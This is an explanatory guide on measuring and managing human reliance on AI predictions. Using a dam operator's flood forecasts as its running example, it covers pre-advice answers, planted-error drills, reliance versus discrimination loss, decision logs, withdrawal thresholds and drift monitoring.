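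Raising reviewers' sensitivity requires better evidence or a better ability to use it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), signs of an error must be available in time, and reviewers must be able to notice them. If operators miss errors because the river gauge reading isn't on their screen, more training won't help much.

### Why the override rate shows little

The easiest figure to collect is how often people override the model. The original reviewer overrides 13.5 of 200 predictions, or 6.75 per cent. At the same override rate, a reviewer who caught all 10 errors and wrongly overrode 3.5 correct predictions would raise accuracy to 98.25 per cent, while one who overrode only correct predictions would lower it to 88.25 per cent.

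If staff almost never override the model, the reason is worth investigating. The model may nearly always be right, or staff may expect trouble if they disagree with it.

Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because a doctor who gives the same diagnosis as a model may have relied on the model or reached it independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that went beyond counting agreement and found no settled set of measures. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so there is less evidence on how these measures work with professionals.

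### Recording decisions before and after advice

A more informative method is to record a person's answer before they see the prediction and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses four categories for cases where either the person's first answer or the prediction is right, but not both. If the first answer was right, keeping it is correct self-reliance, and changing it is over-reliance. If the prediction was right, changing the answer to match it is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance.

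When people estimate a number, researchers can calculate how much weight they gave the advice, as in the pathology experiment. If an operator first expects a peak of 5.0 m, sees a forecast of 4.6 m and settles on 4.9 m, the weight is 0.25, because the operator moved a quarter of the way towards the forecast. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average. The weight can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice. It also doesn't show whether the change made the estimate more accurate, so the owner has to compare both estimates with the actual peak.

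Asking for a first answer takes time and may change how people decide, so an organisation could do it for a random sample of cases. It could also use these answers to measure how well people decide alone, as the second standard requires.

Independent answers can also show how other arrangements would have performed. Berger and colleagues used them to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and, if their answers differ, a second person decides. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4 percentage points on average. But it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, and it let through more of the AI's errors than giving advice did. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time. An organisation concerned mainly about the AI's errors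 might therefore prefer giving people advice, despite its lower overall accuracy.

### Inserting known errors

A good model may make too few errors for an organisation to measure how often reviewers catch them. The organisation can add deliberate errors and count how many of them the reviewers catch.

Airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At the airport studied in that paper, screeners found 88 per cent of the images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of them, about a third showed a visual flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If people can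 recognise a test, the hit rate will overstate how well they detect real threats.

Tests that interrupt normal work can also be misleading. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six of them later read the same images in one session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The session differed from ordinary work in other ways, but a hospital that relied on it alone would have underestimated how many cancers its staff missed.

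Neither study planted errors in a model's advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose doing this but haven't tested it. The investigator chooses an error that the person would avoid if working alone, assesses the risk, plants the error, checks afterwards for harm, and explains the drill to the person. In some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, drills should be limited to a training environment. The dam's owner could likewise plant errors in replays of old storms, which don't move real gates.

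Drills can also change the behaviour they measure. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked volunteers in a laboratory to search images for shapes resembling tumours, and added so many known targets that 44 per cent of the images contained one. The volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from other shapes did not convincingly improve. An organisation should therefore keep drills infrequent and measure false alarms as well as hits.

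The test also needs enough planted errors. If staff catch 8 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 19 to 64 per cent. If they catch 40 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 30 to 50 per cent.

### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases

Someone can follow a model about as often as they should and still follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in how often people follow a model from errors in which cases they follow it, by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

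Suppose the dam operator and the model disagree on 20 nights, the model is right on 12 of them, and the evidence available each evening is enough to tell which is right. The operator follows the model on 15 nights, 9 when it is right and 6 when it is wrong.

| Decision-maker | Nights following the model | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 12 | 20 |
| Ideal, but made to follow the model on 15 nights | 15 | 17 |
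| Operator | 15 | 11 |

Of the 9 lost decisions, 3 come from following the model too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 6 are discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong nights. Telling the operator to trust the model less would address only the reliance loss.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. People did rely on it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should have rejected them. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. An organisation using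 the first standard should check whether its reviewers' judgements could improve much on the AI's before it blames the reviewers.

When every case is different, it is hard to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would perform. With few cases, a computer can find chance patterns that seem to show who was right, which makes staff look worse than they are.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

An organisation can compare past decisions with what happened, but a decision can prevent the outcome that would show whether the prediction was right. Suppose that on each of ten nights the model predicts a flood if the operator holds the water. The operator releases some on eight nights and holds it on two, and the town stays dry on all ten. The predictions on the two nights when the operator held the water were false alarms. The other eight could all have been right or all have been wrong, so between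 0 and 80 per cent of the predictions were right.

Counting only the two nights with a known answer would make the model look useless, but the operator probably held the water on those nights because the storms looked mild. Counting all eight dry nights after a release as false alarms would be worse, because it would treat successful flood prevention as the model's error.

The owner can get some of the missing evidence by measuring things the decision doesn't affect. A release doesn't change how much rain falls or how much water flows into the lake, so the owner can check predictions of both every night. Engineers can then use the measured inflow to estimate how high the river would have risen without a release, though this estimate still depends on a model of the river.

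Experts can also review a sample of past decisions using only the evidence available at the time, without knowing the outcomes. The sample should include cases where nothing went wrong, because a review of disasters alone would miss the times when the same habits worked well.

Planted cases avoid the problem because the tester already knows the answer. Evans and colleagues used cancers that a biopsy had confirmed, and normal images from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

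### What to record for each decision

None of these measures is possible without a record made at the time. For tonight's decision, the dam's log might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| **Model version and time** | Version 3.2, forecast issued at 6 p.m. |
| **Operator's own estimate** | 4.8 m if the water is held, recorded before opening the forecast |
| **Forecast and bounds** | Hold: 4.6 m (3.8 to 5.4 m). Release: 4.1 m (3.3 to 4.9 m) |
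| **Warnings and failed assumptions** | Storm larger than any in the log, so no claim of 90% coverage. Upstream dam plans no release, confirmed by telephone |
| **Decision and time** | Release, 6.40 p.m. |
| **Reason** | The model has no record of a storm this large, and a release is the safe default |
| **Outcome** | Measured peak, added next morning. Peak if held: not observed |

The model version matters because a new version may make different errors from an old one. The warnings refer to entries in the assumptions log, so a reviewer can see whether the operator knew that a condition had failed.

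The reason for an override shows whether the operator was trying to correct the model. An operator who releases water because 300 people are camping by the river may fully accept the forecast. Counting that override as a false alarm would make a sensible decision look like poor judgement.

The owner should keep these records for years, because the AI Act's six-month minimum for automatic logs would cover at most one winter, or about four storms.

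### When to recalibrate, restrict or withdraw a model

The owner should decide in advance which results will lead to action, because withdrawing a model will be harder once staff depend on it. The following rules would suit the dam, though another organisation would need its own thresholds.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The river falls outside the 90% bounds on 17 or more of 100 nights | Recalibrate the bounds |
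| Most of the misses occur in one kind of case, such as storms | Stop using the model for those cases |
| Operators do worse with the model than without it | Withdraw the model |
| Operators with the model do worse than the model alone, after counting costs | Redesign the review, or limit it to cases where it helps |
| Operators regularly miss dangerous errors | Withdraw the model until a safeguard catches them |

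If the bounds had 90 per cent coverage, 17 or more misses in 100 nights would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The third and fourth rows correspond to the two standards. They call for different remedies, because the problem is the model if the combination does worse than the person alone, and the review if it does worse than the model alone. Hunter and colleagues describe removing the AI as an extreme option that may be appropriate when the AI regularly makes dangerous mistakes that employees fail to spot.

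Statistical rules are slow when the important cases are rare. At four a year, the owner would wait five years for another 20 storms. A single serious event should therefore also lead to action. For example, if the upstream dam releases water and the screen gives no warning, the owner should stop using the model for storms until someone finds out why. The plan also has to name who can suspend the model and describe how operators will forecast in the meantime.

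### Who should watch for drift?

Drift is a gradual change that makes a model less reliable, such as a change in the patients a hospital treats. One user rarely sees enough cases to notice it. Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. A doctor who gets 20 predictions a week would see about two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. A hospital with 2,000 predictions a week would have about 200 errors instead of 100, an increase too large to put down to chance.

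Most participants in the heart-sound trial missed even the sudden decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest using software to track changes in how common a disease is and in which groups of patients the system is used on. They add that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability with the doctor. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, also warns against putting a person in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

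Developers and deployers can detect different changes. The developer knows when it has altered the model and can combine errors from every place that uses it, which matters for a dam with only four storms a year. The deployer has the records of decisions and outcomes, and knows about local changes such as a new policy of holding more water for summer. A lack of reports from one operator is not evidence that the model still works, but operators should report anything odd, since they may be the first to see that a flood has moved the gravel in the river channel.
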